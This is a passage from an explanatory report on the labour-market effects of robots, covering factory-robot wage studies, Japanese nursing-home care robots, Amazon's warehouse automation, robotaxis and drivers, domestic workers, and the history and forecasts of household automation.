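The last two columns are more informative because they compare the same person's pay before and after adoption. The earlier columns also reflect differences between people. For example, firms that later bought robots already employed workers with higher earning potential in jobs that robots couldn't do.

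In the same-person comparison, affected workers' losses are small, and for routine blue-collar workers they are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence for a widening wage gap within firms is stronger. After adoption, affected workers' wages fell by 2 to 3 percent relative to their colleagues' wages.

Few of these workers lost their jobs, possibly because Dutch law makes dismissals difficult, but many worked fewer hours. The wage figures in the table are averages over all the years of data after adoption, so they don't show whether the gap kept growing. They also can't include people the firm would have hired without the robots, the group that lost most in Germany.

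Adoption by competitors also increased inequality. It raised wages for unaffected workers even at firms without robots, presumably because all the firms competed for the same technicians and managers. Affected workers at those firms fell behind their colleagues in pay.

Robots can also harm people who keep their jobs and their current pay. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution, measures the "career value" of an occupation, which is the lifetime earnings a person in it can expect, given local wages and how often people in that occupation move to others. It calculates career value from more than 18 million résumés and official wage data, and uses European robot adoption as an instrument, as in the US study.

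One more robot per thousand workers reduced local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from production work into management. The effect was largest for people with 6 to 20 years of experience, and a college education did little to reduce it.

Robots explain roughly a tenth of the general decline in career mobility between 2000 and 2016. Over that period, the contribution of career moves to lifetime earnings fell by about $12,500. Each additional robot per thousand workers accounts for about $1,120 of that fall, and the United States added slightly more than one robot per thousand workers. The one-tenth figure is rough, partly because it applies local estimates to the whole country and partly because factory workers are probably less likely than office workers to post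 a résumé online.

### Do the results carry over to household robots?

The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per industrial robot does not apply to household robots. If one in a hundred US households had a robot, there would be about 1.3 million of them, and at that rate they would eliminate 4.3 million jobs, about as many as there are home care aides in the country. That is implausible for machines that take minutes to fold a pair of trousers. An industrial robot does the work of about three people in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, while the household robot in the cost example above does the equivalent of about 19 hours of human work a month, or roughly an eighth of a full-time job. Many of today's household humanoids wouldn't count as robots in these studies, because the IFR's definition excludes machines that need a human operator.

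The pattern of who loses, who gains and how the losses spread might carry over to household robots. There are several reasons to expect these robots to harm workers more than factory robots did.

- **Fewer jobs to move to.** German workers found new jobs in services. Robots that clean, carry and care would take over tasks in the same part of the economy that absorbed people from factories.
- **No employer to retrain people.** German factory workers kept their jobs by moving to other tasks in the same plant. A self-employed cleaner with ten clients has no other department to move to, and usually no union.
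- **Less room to grow.** A factory with robots can win customers around the world and hire more people to serve them. A household that buys a robot has no customers.
- **More general machines.** A capable embodied agent might do most of a cleaner's work, not just one task.
- **Scale.** Industrial robots were rare during the years that economists studied, with about 1.4 per thousand US workers in the late 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the effects may be different once robots are widespread.

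Other differences point towards smaller losses. Much of the work in homes is unpaid or goes undone. Adoption is also likely to be slower. In manufacturing, large plants lead adoption because they can keep a robot busy, but a household is about as small as a workplace can be. Low pay further weakens the incentive to adopt robots, since employers respond to labour costs. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption in US manufacturing by about 8 percent.

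Demand for care is also growing as the population ages. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of Europe's lead in industrial robots to a shortage of middle-aged workers. Robots that fill vacancies do less harm than robots that replace people. But they find that robots that become common in one country because workers are scarce can spread to countries where workers are not scarce.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, argue that robots have become much better at working in cluttered, unpredictable places, which was one of the main obstacles to automation that Frey and Osborne identified in their 2013 forecast. They found that occupations with a high or moderate risk in that forecast had weaker employment between 2019 and 2024 than low-risk ones, while wages rose in all groups. Robots probably had little to do with this, since few worked outside factories and warehouses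 in those years, and the pandemic hit many of the same occupations.

The most relevant evidence for home care comes from nursing homes. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots also had more employees and kept them longer, especially care workers on non-regular contracts. This result is more encouraging than those from US factories, but it has the same weakness as other studies of adopters, because a growing nursing home may buy robots and hire staff for the same reason.

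## What has happened where robots entered care homes, warehouses and driving?

Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people than similar homes without them, with the additional staff mostly on part-time or temporary contracts. Amazon has installed more than a million warehouse robots while its workforce stayed about the same size, and it reportedly plans to avoid hundreds of thousands of future hires. Robotaxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but there is little good evidence on how they affect drivers' earnings. Work in these settings is closer to household work than factory work is, but the robots belong to companies or institutions that can keep them in use.

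### How Japan's subsidies help to isolate the effect of robots

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, used Japanese subsidies to separate the effect of robots from the growth of the nursing homes that buy them. From 2015, some prefectures (regional governments) paid half the price of a care robot, usually up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Each prefecture planned how many robots it would subsidise, from none to slightly more than one per nursing home, so a home's chance of getting a subsidised robot depended partly on its location, whether or not it was growing.

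The economists took these steps:

1. They took survey answers from 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26 percent had at least one robot.
2. They used each prefecture's planned number of subsidised robots per home to predict which homes would have one. An extra planned robot per home raised the probability by 43 percentage points.
3. They compared predicted adoption with staffing, and controlled for the number of residents and their needs, the home's other equipment and management, and the local labour market.

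Like the European robot data in the US factory study, the subsidies are a useful instrument only if they affected staffing solely through robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and 43 of the 47 had introduced them by 2019, so the differences in 2017 largely reflected when prefectures introduced them. But the subsidies came from a larger fund for improving elder care, and prefectures that subsidised robots early may also have been quick to help their nursing homes in other ways that the study did not control for.

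Most of the robots were simple:

| Kind of robot | What it does | Share of homes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Detects that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Helps a care worker lift someone, for example from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps a resident move around, use the toilet or bathe | 5.3% |
| Communication | Gives residents comfort and company | 2.8% |

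### More staff, but perhaps not more hours

The subsidy-based estimates are much larger than those from a simple comparison of homes with and without robots.

| Difference at homes with robots | Simple comparison | Subsidy-based estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care workers | +4% | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% |
| Managers who call retention a problem | −2 points | −26 points |

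All of the increase came from non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular employees didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. An average home in the sample has 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase means about 12 more people, which is a lot to attribute to a few bed sensors. It is also unclear where the money for the extra staff would come from, since the government fixes the prices that homes charge, the main type of home is about 97 percent full, and robots had no significant effect on revenue. The retention estimate is suspiciously large too, since only about a third of managers reported retention problems. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with hiring difficulties are more likely to buy robots, which would make the simple comparison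 too low. That is plausible, but the bias would have to be large enough to explain a sixfold difference between the two estimates for care workers.

The survey of homes in 2020 and 2022 by Lee and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the subsidy study, gives much smaller numbers. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that having 10 percent more robots was associated with 0.24 percent more employees, and doubling the number of monitoring robots with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses per home. These correlations could reflect other changes at the homes, but their size is more plausible.

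Care homes can employ more people without using more hours of labour. The 2017 survey didn't record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that homes may have replaced full-time workers with a larger number of part-timers. Suppose a home has 30 regular care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 non-regular ones on 20 hours, for a total of 1,440 hours. If it changes to 24 of each, the total stays the same, but headcount rises from 42 to 48, or 14 percent. According to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), the number of full-time care workers fell by 3 percent in the later survey while total employment of care workers and nurses rose, which is consistent with a shift to part-time work.

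Evidence on pay is weak. In 2017, homes with and without robots paid care workers almost exactly the same monthly wage. A 2021 working paper version of the subsidy study estimated the effect of robots on wages, but the published article omits that estimate. Resignations probably fell. The later survey found a decline, but the fall in turnover in the 2017 data was too small to distinguish from chance.

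Quality of care seems to have improved. ITIF reports 26 percent fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying in one position for too long) and 7 percent fewer falls at night. Homes with more robots also restrained residents less often. But homes that used mobility robots had more falls.

### A care home where robots added work

The ethnographer James Wright reached a much gloomier conclusion after seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura, which had 80 residents and 37 care staff. The home tried a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper for six weeks each. The robots gave staff more tasks, took some of the skill out of care and raised costs. Anne Allison, who reviewed Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), recounts that the home's director decided none of the three had saved enough labour to be worth keeping.

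Much of the extra work was looking after the robots. Wright told the anthropologist Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise classes, but a class led by a humanoid robot may still need a person. In Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026), a columnist describes a class at another facility where a human handler beside Pepper did the same motions.

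More surprisingly, the staff also rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though more than 80 percent of the staff reported back pain, which Hug was meant to prevent. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one worker said that the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage".

Sakura may not be unusual. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots, and found that the homes had largely stopped using them within a few months. In 2019, only about 10 percent of more than 9,000 elder care facilities had introduced any care robot, compared with 26 percent of the 2017 nursing home sample. The 2019 figure is presumably lower because it includes providers of home and day care.

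### Do the surveys and the fieldwork conflict?

Neither the economists nor Wright found robots replacing staff. A home might need more people because its robots create work, which would explain both the larger headcount and the extra tasks at Sakura. But staff should then have been more likely to leave, and the surveys suggest they were less likely to.

A better explanation is that they mostly studied different machines. The most common robots in the surveys monitor residents in bed, and these had the strongest association with staffing. A bed sensor stays in place and can spare a night worker a walk to a resident's room, while Hug has to be fetched and then replaces some of the physical contact that staff value. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

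The economists and Wright also relied on accounts from different people. In a survey of more than 700 nursing home managers, 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve care workers' mental stress. Only 42 percent of the workers in the government survey said the robots had reduced their own psychological burden. The questions differed, but managers may well be too optimistic about machines they chose to buy.

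Researchers still disagree about what happens to the time that robots free up. Lee and colleagues found that care workers shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks, but Wright saw staff moving machines around when they could have been talking to residents. The six-week Sakura trial probably shows robots at their worst, because it includes all the trouble of learning to use them and little of the later benefit. The 2017 survey has the opposite problem, because it counts a home as an adopter even if its robot goes unused.

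Wright warned that care robots would make the work more precarious, and the new jobs in the survey data were on less secure contracts. He thought this might happen as robots made it easier to employ migrant caregivers, but Eggleston and colleagues found no sign that robots caused homes to hire more foreign workers.

Sakura eventually adopted one kind of robot. It bought robot vacuums, which took over floor cleaning, a job the care workers didn't want.

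### Amazon's robots and its workforce

Amazon is the largest test of robots in warehouses. It has more than a million warehouse robots and more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Ars Technica article. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, thinks it may have as many as 1.5 million robots, or about one per employee.

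Over a longer period, Amazon's robots and workforce grew together. Picciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces an October 2025 New York Times report that the company's US workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to almost 1.2 million. Most of that growth came by the end of 2021, when Amazon already employed about 1.6 million people worldwide. Its worldwide headcount has been roughly flat since then, while it has installed most of its robots and sold more goods. Part of this plateau is a correction after very rapid hiring during the pandemic, so robots don't explain all of it.

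The Times report drew on internal documents from Amazon's automation team. The team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. According to The Independent, Amazon could sell twice as many products by 2033 without a larger US workforce, avoiding more than 600,000 hires. Particle.news' *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations* adds that a heavily automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs about 25 percent fewer staff, and that Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites.

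*Amazon automation plans could displace 600000 jobs by 2033* reports Amazon's reply that the documents gave an "incomplete and misleading picture" and reflected the view of a single team. Amazon also pointed to its plans to hire 250,000 seasonal workers that year. Hale (2026) reports in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* that in October 2026 the company announced record hiring for the Christmas season. Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about the plan, though, because most of those jobs end after the holidays, and a company that needs fewer permanent staff may still need many temporary ones at its busiest time.

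Another reason for some scepticism about the numbers in the documents is that they may not add up. If 40 warehouses would each have needed 4,000 workers (an invented but generous figure), a 25 percent reduction would avoid 40,000 jobs, only a quarter of the 160,000 that Amazon expected to avoid by 2027. The rest would have to come from deeper cuts or from other sites.

Amazon's expected savings were about $0.30 per item, or $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. If the avoided hires build up evenly to 160,000 over those three years, Amazon avoids paying for 240,000 years of work and saves $52,500 for each. A full-time worker on $20 an hour costs an employer about that much with benefits and payroll taxes, so the savings may leave out much of the cost of the robots. Thirty cents is a small part of the price of most items. Even if Amazon cut prices by the full amount, it would attract few extra customers,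 so the productivity effect would be weak.

Some automation plans also fail. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, on its website (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). By February 2026, it had stopped using the system in its operations.

### Jobs that never appear

If a new Amazon warehouse employs 3,000 people but would have employed 4,000 without robots, the robots have displaced 1,000 jobs, even though nobody lost a job and the town gained 3,000. The displacement appears only in comparison with the warehouse Amazon would have built without robots.

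Layoff figures don't include warehouse jobs that an employer decides not to create, and no law requires the employer to announce those decisions. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and journalists report office cuts quickly. In December 2026, for example, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported that the company was eliminating hundreds of roles in retail and human resources. Someone who relied on layoff reports would conclude that automation at Amazon mainly threatens office workers.

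Job advertisements can mislead in the same way. An employer with high turnover has to keep hiring to stay the same size, so Amazon could advertise many warehouse jobs every year while its workforce didn't grow. A better measure is the number of labour hours per package over time. It should include contractors, since many of the people who deliver Amazon's packages work for other companies. Even that ratio combines the effect of robots with the effects of better software and faster work.

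As with the young Germans in the factory studies, the people who lose out are those who would have taken the jobs. Their loss can be milder than a dismissal, because they haven't built a life around a particular job. How much they lose depends mostly on what other work is available near the warehouse.

Robots change the jobs of people who already work in warehouses. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a Business Insider visit to an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots transport goods, sort packages and move trailers. Staff there now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. Some of this is a reinstatement effect, in which automation creates new tasks for workers. These tasks are unlikely to replace all the old ones, because a robot that needed as much human attention as it saved wouldn't be worth buying. Such warehouses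 have fewer severe injuries but more minor ones.

*Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025) estimates that tasks equivalent to about 380,000 full-time US jobs, or 17 percent of the warehouse and logistics workforce, fall among the 15 percent of activities most exposed to AI. The 15 percent cutoff is arbitrary, and the paper measures exposure using news articles about automation rather than tests of robots. It notes that warehouses still rely heavily on people for picking, sorting and handling exceptions such as damaged or unusual items.

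### Robotaxis and drivers

Robotaxis are the nearest thing to an embodied agent working at scale in an open environment, though they do only one task. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week.

Half a million weekly rides is still a modest amount of work, equal to that of about 6,250 full-time drivers if each completes two trips an hour for 40 hours a week. The number of drivers displaced is smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Robotaxis also need people to clean and charge them, and to help when a car gets stuck. But Waymo operates in a limited number of cities, so the effect on drivers there could be large even if it is too small to show up in national statistics.

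Evidence on earnings is mostly complaints and anecdotes. For example, taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, complained in 2024 that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were taking their passengers, but their complaints don't show how much income they lost or whether the robotaxis were the cause.

Even with good data, hourly earnings could mislead us about how robotaxis affect drivers. Suppose drivers in a city complete 100,000 trips a week. At two trips an hour and $12 a trip, they earn $24 an hour before expenses. Robotaxis then take 20,000 of the trips.

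- If drivers stay online for as many hours as before, each completes 1.6 trips an hour and earns $19.20.
- If a fifth of the driving hours disappear because people give up or work less, the remaining drivers still earn $24 an hour.

Drivers as a group lose $240,000 a week in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at hourly earnings would find a 20 percent drop in one and no effect in the other. Ride-hail drivers can log on and off when they like, so the real result is probably somewhere in between, with more of the loss coming from fewer hours worked as time passes.

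Growth makes the loss even harder to see. If the market expands from 100,000 to 125,000 trips and robotaxis take 25,000, drivers still have as many trips as before. Nobody was displaced if the extra passengers came because of the robotaxis, but if they would have come anyway because the city was growing, drivers have missed out on a quarter more work, just as warehouse workers miss out on jobs that Amazon doesn't create.

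A researcher could compare drivers in cities with and without robotaxis, but companies choose where to launch and probably prefer cities with strong demand. Drivers may also move to areas that robotaxis don't serve, which would lower earnings there and make the comparison understate the harm to drivers. Ride-hail companies have the best data, but they also have a financial interest in the findings. Uber, for instance, has offered its customers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

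### Why the outcomes differ

A shortage of workers seems to explain much of the good results from Japan. Care work there has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average occupation, and official estimates put the shortage at 570,000 care workers by 2040. A home that can't fill its vacancies can use the time robots save to cover the gaps. Ride-hailing doesn't have a similar stock of unfilled jobs, because almost anyone with a suitable car can start driving.

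The share of the job that a robot takes over matters just as much. Where robots take over 25 percent of the work, as at Shreveport, demand has to grow by 33 percent to keep employment steady. Amazon expected to double its sales without adding staff, which would halve the labour per product. A robotaxi does nearly all of a driver's work, so no increase in ridership can restore the driving jobs. A bed sensor takes over a few checks at night, and staff still wash, feed and talk to residents.

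Funding rules can determine who gets the money saved when robots reduce labour. Japanese nursing homes are non-profit and can't compete on price, so they can spend the savings on staff or better care instead of paying shareholders or cutting fees. Staffing rules probably didn't protect jobs. They require one care worker or nurse for every three residents, while the average long-stay home has one for every 1.2. If staff are counted by headcount rather than hours, the average home could lose more than half of them and still comply.

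Home care could turn out differently, depending on how public programmes pay agencies. If a programme pays for each hour of care, a robot that shortens visits reduces the agency's income, so the agency has little reason to buy one. If the programme pays a fixed amount per client, the agency keeps whatever it saves and has a reason to send the aide home earlier.

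## What would household robots change for domestic workers and for unpaid housework?

Household robots would mostly take over unpaid work, which women do more of than men. Paid domestic workers do a much smaller share of the world's housework, but they have more to lose, because most of them work without social insurance. The closest precedent is the spread of washing machines and vacuum cleaners in the twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how much time those machines saved.

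### Domestic workers and their protections

A domestic worker is a person paid to work in or for a private household, such as a cleaner, a nanny or a live-in housekeeper. WIEGO, a research network on informal work, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, jointly estimated that there are about 75.6 million domestic workers worldwide (WIEGO, *Domestic workers worldwide*). The ILO published the estimate in 2021, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one. *If It's About Care, It's About Domestic Workers* (2025), by the International Domestic Workers Federation, still gives the number as "over 75 million".

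About three quarters of domestic workers are women. Developing and emerging countries have 62.2 million domestic workers, and developed countries have 13.4 million (Bonnet, Carré and Vanek, 2022, *Domestic Workers in the World*). Domestic work accounts for a third of women's employment in the Arab States and 11.3 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only 1.6 percent in Europe and Central Asia (ILO, 2021).

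Most domestic workers have little protection if they lose a job. Citing ILO figures, IDWF (2024) reports that 81.2 percent work informally, national labour law excludes 36.1 percent, and 50.1 percent have no legal right to social security. Only 6 percent are covered in practice by every branch of social security, according to another IDWF statement (2024). On average, they earn 56 percent of what other workers earn (IDWF, 2025). Informal workers who lose a job usually get no severance pay or unemployment benefit, and on such low pay they have probably saved little.

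Migrant domestic workers who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country, since many need a job to keep it and some visas tie them to a single employer. Those who live with their employer lose their home too. Many support relatives abroad. If a housekeeper earns $400 a month and sends $250 of it home (invented numbers), most of the loss falls on a family in another country, and surveys in the country where the robot is used would not count it.

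At the height of the pandemic, between 25 and 50 percent of domestic workers in the Americas lost their jobs, as did between 5 and 20 percent in most European countries, according to ILO figures in an AFP report in Business Recorder. Among other employees, losses stayed below 15 percent in most countries. IDWF's annual report for 2021 describes undocumented workers who had no other income and live-in workers who lost their lodging. Robots would arrive much more gradually than a lockdown, so these figures are little help in estimating how many jobs robots would remove, but the pandemic does show how little protection domestic workers have when they lose work.

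### Who does the unpaid work

In 2025, American women spent an average of 2 hours 23 minutes a day on household activities and men spent 1 hour 35 minutes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. The gap is widest for the indoor chores that household robots are meant to do.

| Activity | Women, minutes per day | Men, minutes per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
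| Preparing food and drink | 41 | 25 |
| Cleaning indoors | 27 | 12 |
| Laundry | 16 | 4 |
| Cleaning up the kitchen | 13 | 5 |
| Lawn and garden | 8 | 16 |
| All household activities | 143 | 95 |

These figures are averages over everyone aged 15 or older, including people who did no housework that day. They come from telephone interviews with about 6,100 people about one day each, and they include only a person's main activity, so laundry that runs while somebody cooks isn't counted. Childcare is counted separately. Among adults living with a child under six, women spend 2.8 hours a day on it as their main activity and men 1.7, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

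The division is more unequal in some other rich countries. Working-age men in Japan spend 18 percent as much time on domestic work as women do, and men in the UK spend 56 percent as much, according to background figures in *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a forecast of household automation.

Far more housework is unpaid than paid. The average American spends 39 minutes a day on indoor cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up. Across roughly 275 million people, that is about 65 billion hours a year, or the work of 33 million full-time employees, compared with the country's 1.4 million maids and housekeepers. If robots took over the same share of paid and unpaid housework, more than 95 percent of the hours they replaced would be unpaid. But robots won't spread evenly, because households that can afford a cleaner are also more likely to be able to afford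 a robot.

### Did appliances free women's time?

In 1890, 24 percent of American homes had running water, and the average household carried 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) argue that the machines that ended this labour also led married women to take paid jobs. In a 1940s test they cite, a farm wife, Mrs. Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load of laundry by hand and 4.5 hours to iron it. With electrical equipment, she washed it in 41 minutes and ironed it in 1.75 hours.

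Their argument rests on a model in which each couple values goods bought in the market (*m*), goods made at home such as meals and clean clothes (*n*), and leisure (*l*):

$$\mu \ln m + \nu \ln n + (1-\mu-\nu) \ln l$$

The Greek letters are weights. In the model, the husband always has a job and the wife does all the housework. In each period, the couple decides whether to buy the new appliances or wait for a lower price, and whether the wife should take a job with fixed hours. The new appliances produce more home goods with less labour.

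Because the formula uses logarithms, the effect of the wife taking a job depends on the percentage by which the couple's leisure falls. A couple has about 224 waking hours a week. If the husband works 40 hours and housework takes 58, the economists' figure for 1900, the couple has 126 hours of leisure. A 40-hour job for the wife cuts that by 32 percent. If housework takes only 18 hours, their figure for 1975, the couple has 166 hours of leisure and the same job cuts it by 24 percent. Because the proportional loss of leisure is smaller, more wives take a job at any given wage.

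Greenwood and colleagues then simulated the twentieth century, with appliance prices falling at their historical rate and women's pay rising relative to men's. The simulated share of married women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points, close to the actual rise. Cheaper appliances alone produced 28 of those points and the narrower pay gap alone produced 10. The other 13 came from the two changes combined, because higher pay attracts few women into jobs when housework takes up their day.

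The simulation shows only that appliances could have had this effect. In its main version, buying the machines automatically reduces a household's housework, so a family can't keep working the same hours and have a cleaner home. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan thinks that families did this. In American Heritage's *Less Work For Mother?*, she reports that full-time housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week both in the early twentieth century and around 1980. Employed wives worked about 35 hours at home on top of their jobs.

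She gives several reasons. As homes got larger, women went from beating their rugs twice a year to vacuuming them every week. Families changed their clothes and sheets more often, so that by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Grocers and doctors stopped coming to the house once housewives had cars, so women did the travelling. Some of the work that machines made easier had been done by a servant or laundress before the housewife took it over.

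Greenwood and colleagues' figures of 58 and 18 hours don't contradict Cowan's 50 to 60, because they measure different things. The 18 hours cover only cooking, laundry and cleaning, averaged across households, including those where the wife had a job. Cowan also counts shopping and driving, and her main figure is for women without jobs.

Better data mostly support Cowan on hours. The economist Valerie Ramey used thousands of time diaries to estimate weekly housework hours back to 1900. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008) summarises her results. Housewives' time fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and changes in education and in the number and age of children explain the whole drop. Women as a whole did 18 fewer hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, but men did 13 more. After adjusting for household size, Ramey found the total was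 roughly constant.

An appliance can make a job possible without shortening a housewife's week, so constant hours don't refute Greenwood and colleagues' main claim. A woman with a washing machine can choose to do only the minimum of housework, and employed women evidently did less than housewives. Cowan partly agrees, though she thinks most married women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances helped by making a double day of paid and unpaid work physically bearable. Electrification may also have raised women's employment by creating more jobs for skilled women. Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, estimates that this accounts for a quarter of the rise in women's labour force participation between 1880 and 1940.

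If the amount of laundry rises tenfold while the hours spent on it stay the same, the labour per load has fallen by about 90 percent. With an appliance, somebody still has to sort, fill, empty and fold every extra load. A household robot that worked without supervision would do the extra loads itself, so rising standards would take up the robot's time instead of a woman's. Today's robots need somebody to stay home, tidy up first or check the result, so Cowan's history is a good warning that rising standards could use up the time these robots save.

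### What became of servants

*The Number of Servants, 1900-1940* (Stigler, 1946) reports that the number of domestic servants in the United States rose from about 1.5 million in 1900 to 2.1 million in 1940, the period when appliances first spread. But the number of families grew faster, so servants per 1,000 families fell from 94 to 60. Servants also became scarcer relative to families in Britain and Germany. Cowan links the vacuum cleaner to a sharp drop in servant numbers between 1910 and 1920. Stigler considered that drop at least partly a quirk of the census, though he found that the ratio of servants to families fell most in that decade.

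The totals combine specialists and generalists, whose numbers moved in opposite directions. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of laundresses and launderers in private homes fell by 42 percent, from 358,000 to 207,000, while the number of cooks and other servants rose by 17 percent. By 1941, about half of American households had an electric washer or could use one in their building. The Depression and commercial laundries may explain some of the fall in laundry workers. Still, the task framework would predict this pattern, since a washing machine does most of a laundress's job and only a little of a general servant's.

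In *Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900-1940*, Stigler attributed the lower demand per family to factors including smaller families, new technology, and the movement of work such as baking out of the home. Supply mattered as well. More than half of female servants were immigrants or Black women, whom discrimination and lack of schooling kept out of other jobs, and many left when better jobs opened up. He cites an estimate that the number of servants fell by a fifth in the United States and by two thirds in the United Kingdom between 1939 and 1944, when the war economy needed workers. People who leave for a better job are not displaced, so the decline of domestic service is a poor guide to what happens to a cleaner replaced by a machine.

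Stigler guessed that about a million servants would remain a generation later. Paid household help has since become more common again. *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy* (Krenz and Strulik, 2025) models the US economy from 1900 to 2020, with chores divided among machines, servants and household members. In the model, household automation explains the decline in servants up to 1960. After that, automation in companies raised the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, so more households could afford to hire help. Data from US metropolitan areas for 2005 to 2020 support the link between inequality and paid help.

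If Krenz and Strulik are right, automation outside the home also affects demand for cleaners. Warehouse robots that hold down unskilled pay could increase that demand even while household robots reduce it. Language models could reduce it too if they lower the pay of the lawyers and managers who hire cleaners.

### What experts forecast in 2021

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first detailed forecast for unpaid housework. Between September 2020 and June 2021, they asked 65 AI experts in Japan and the UK what percentage of the time spent on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated in five and in ten years. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered separately, read anonymous summaries and explanations of the other answers, and could then revise their own, as 57 did.

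On average, the experts expected that 27 percent of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39 percent within ten. The table shows the tasks with the highest and lowest estimates and some in between.

| Task | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
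| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Experts' estimates of how much could be automated within ten years averaged 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care work. Many explained their low estimates for care by saying that people might not accept machines looking after children, although they had been told to consider only technical feasibility. The care estimates therefore partly reflect the attitudes experts expected people to have.

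The experts' estimates of how much domestic work could be automated in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 percent. British experts averaged 42 percent and Japanese experts 36. In the UK, men gave higher estimates than women (46 against 38 percent), but in Japan men gave slightly lower ones (35 against 38). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in expert jobs do so little housework that they see little demand for automating it. Experts in corporate research and start-ups gave the lowest average, 35 percent, compared with 40 for academics and 42 for people in business. The gap is small, but it is a little worrying that the people closest to building the products expected the least automation.

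The five years covered by the forecasts have passed, and the forecasts look too high for physical chores. A robot vacuum does the floors, which might be a third of cleaning, but no household can buy a robot that does a third of its folding or cooking without help. The experts may have been too cautious about tasks that consist mostly of information. Chatbots can now tutor a child in most school subjects, and the 45 percent forecast for grocery shopping is plausible given online ordering, because the study counted any use of AI technology as automation.

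Time diaries do not yet show people spending less time on housework. *A new study on how Americans spend their time at home*, from Reader's Digest, gives Pew Research Center averages for 2022 to 2024 of 2 hours 19 minutes a day for women and 1 hour 34 minutes for men, almost the same as in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, which covered two other countries and estimated what could be automated rather than what people would use. The ten-year forecasts run to 2030 and 2031, and they could still prove too low given how fast the AI is improving.

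*The future of unpaid work*, by Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, applied earlier estimates of how automatable paid jobs are to domestic tasks and concluded that machines could take over 50 to 60 percent of unpaid work time. This is higher than the expert panel's estimate, but the expert panel is probably the better source because the earlier estimates have the same weaknesses as the Frey and Osborne forecast.

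### Whose time, and whose job?

If the ten-year forecasts for cooking, cleaning, laundry and dishes came true and American households used all of the automation, women would save about 44 minutes a day and men about 21. The gap between them in time spent on household activities would shrink from 48 minutes a day to about 25 without men doing more housework. Saving 44 minutes a day adds up to about five hours a week, a substantial gain for a woman who also has a job, and the gain could be much larger for someone who runs a household alone.

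Cheap robots could also help families that have never been able to hire a cleaner. According to Ramey, poor families in 1900 spent no more time on housework than richer ones, but they had dirtier clothes and plainer meals because cleanliness was a luxury.

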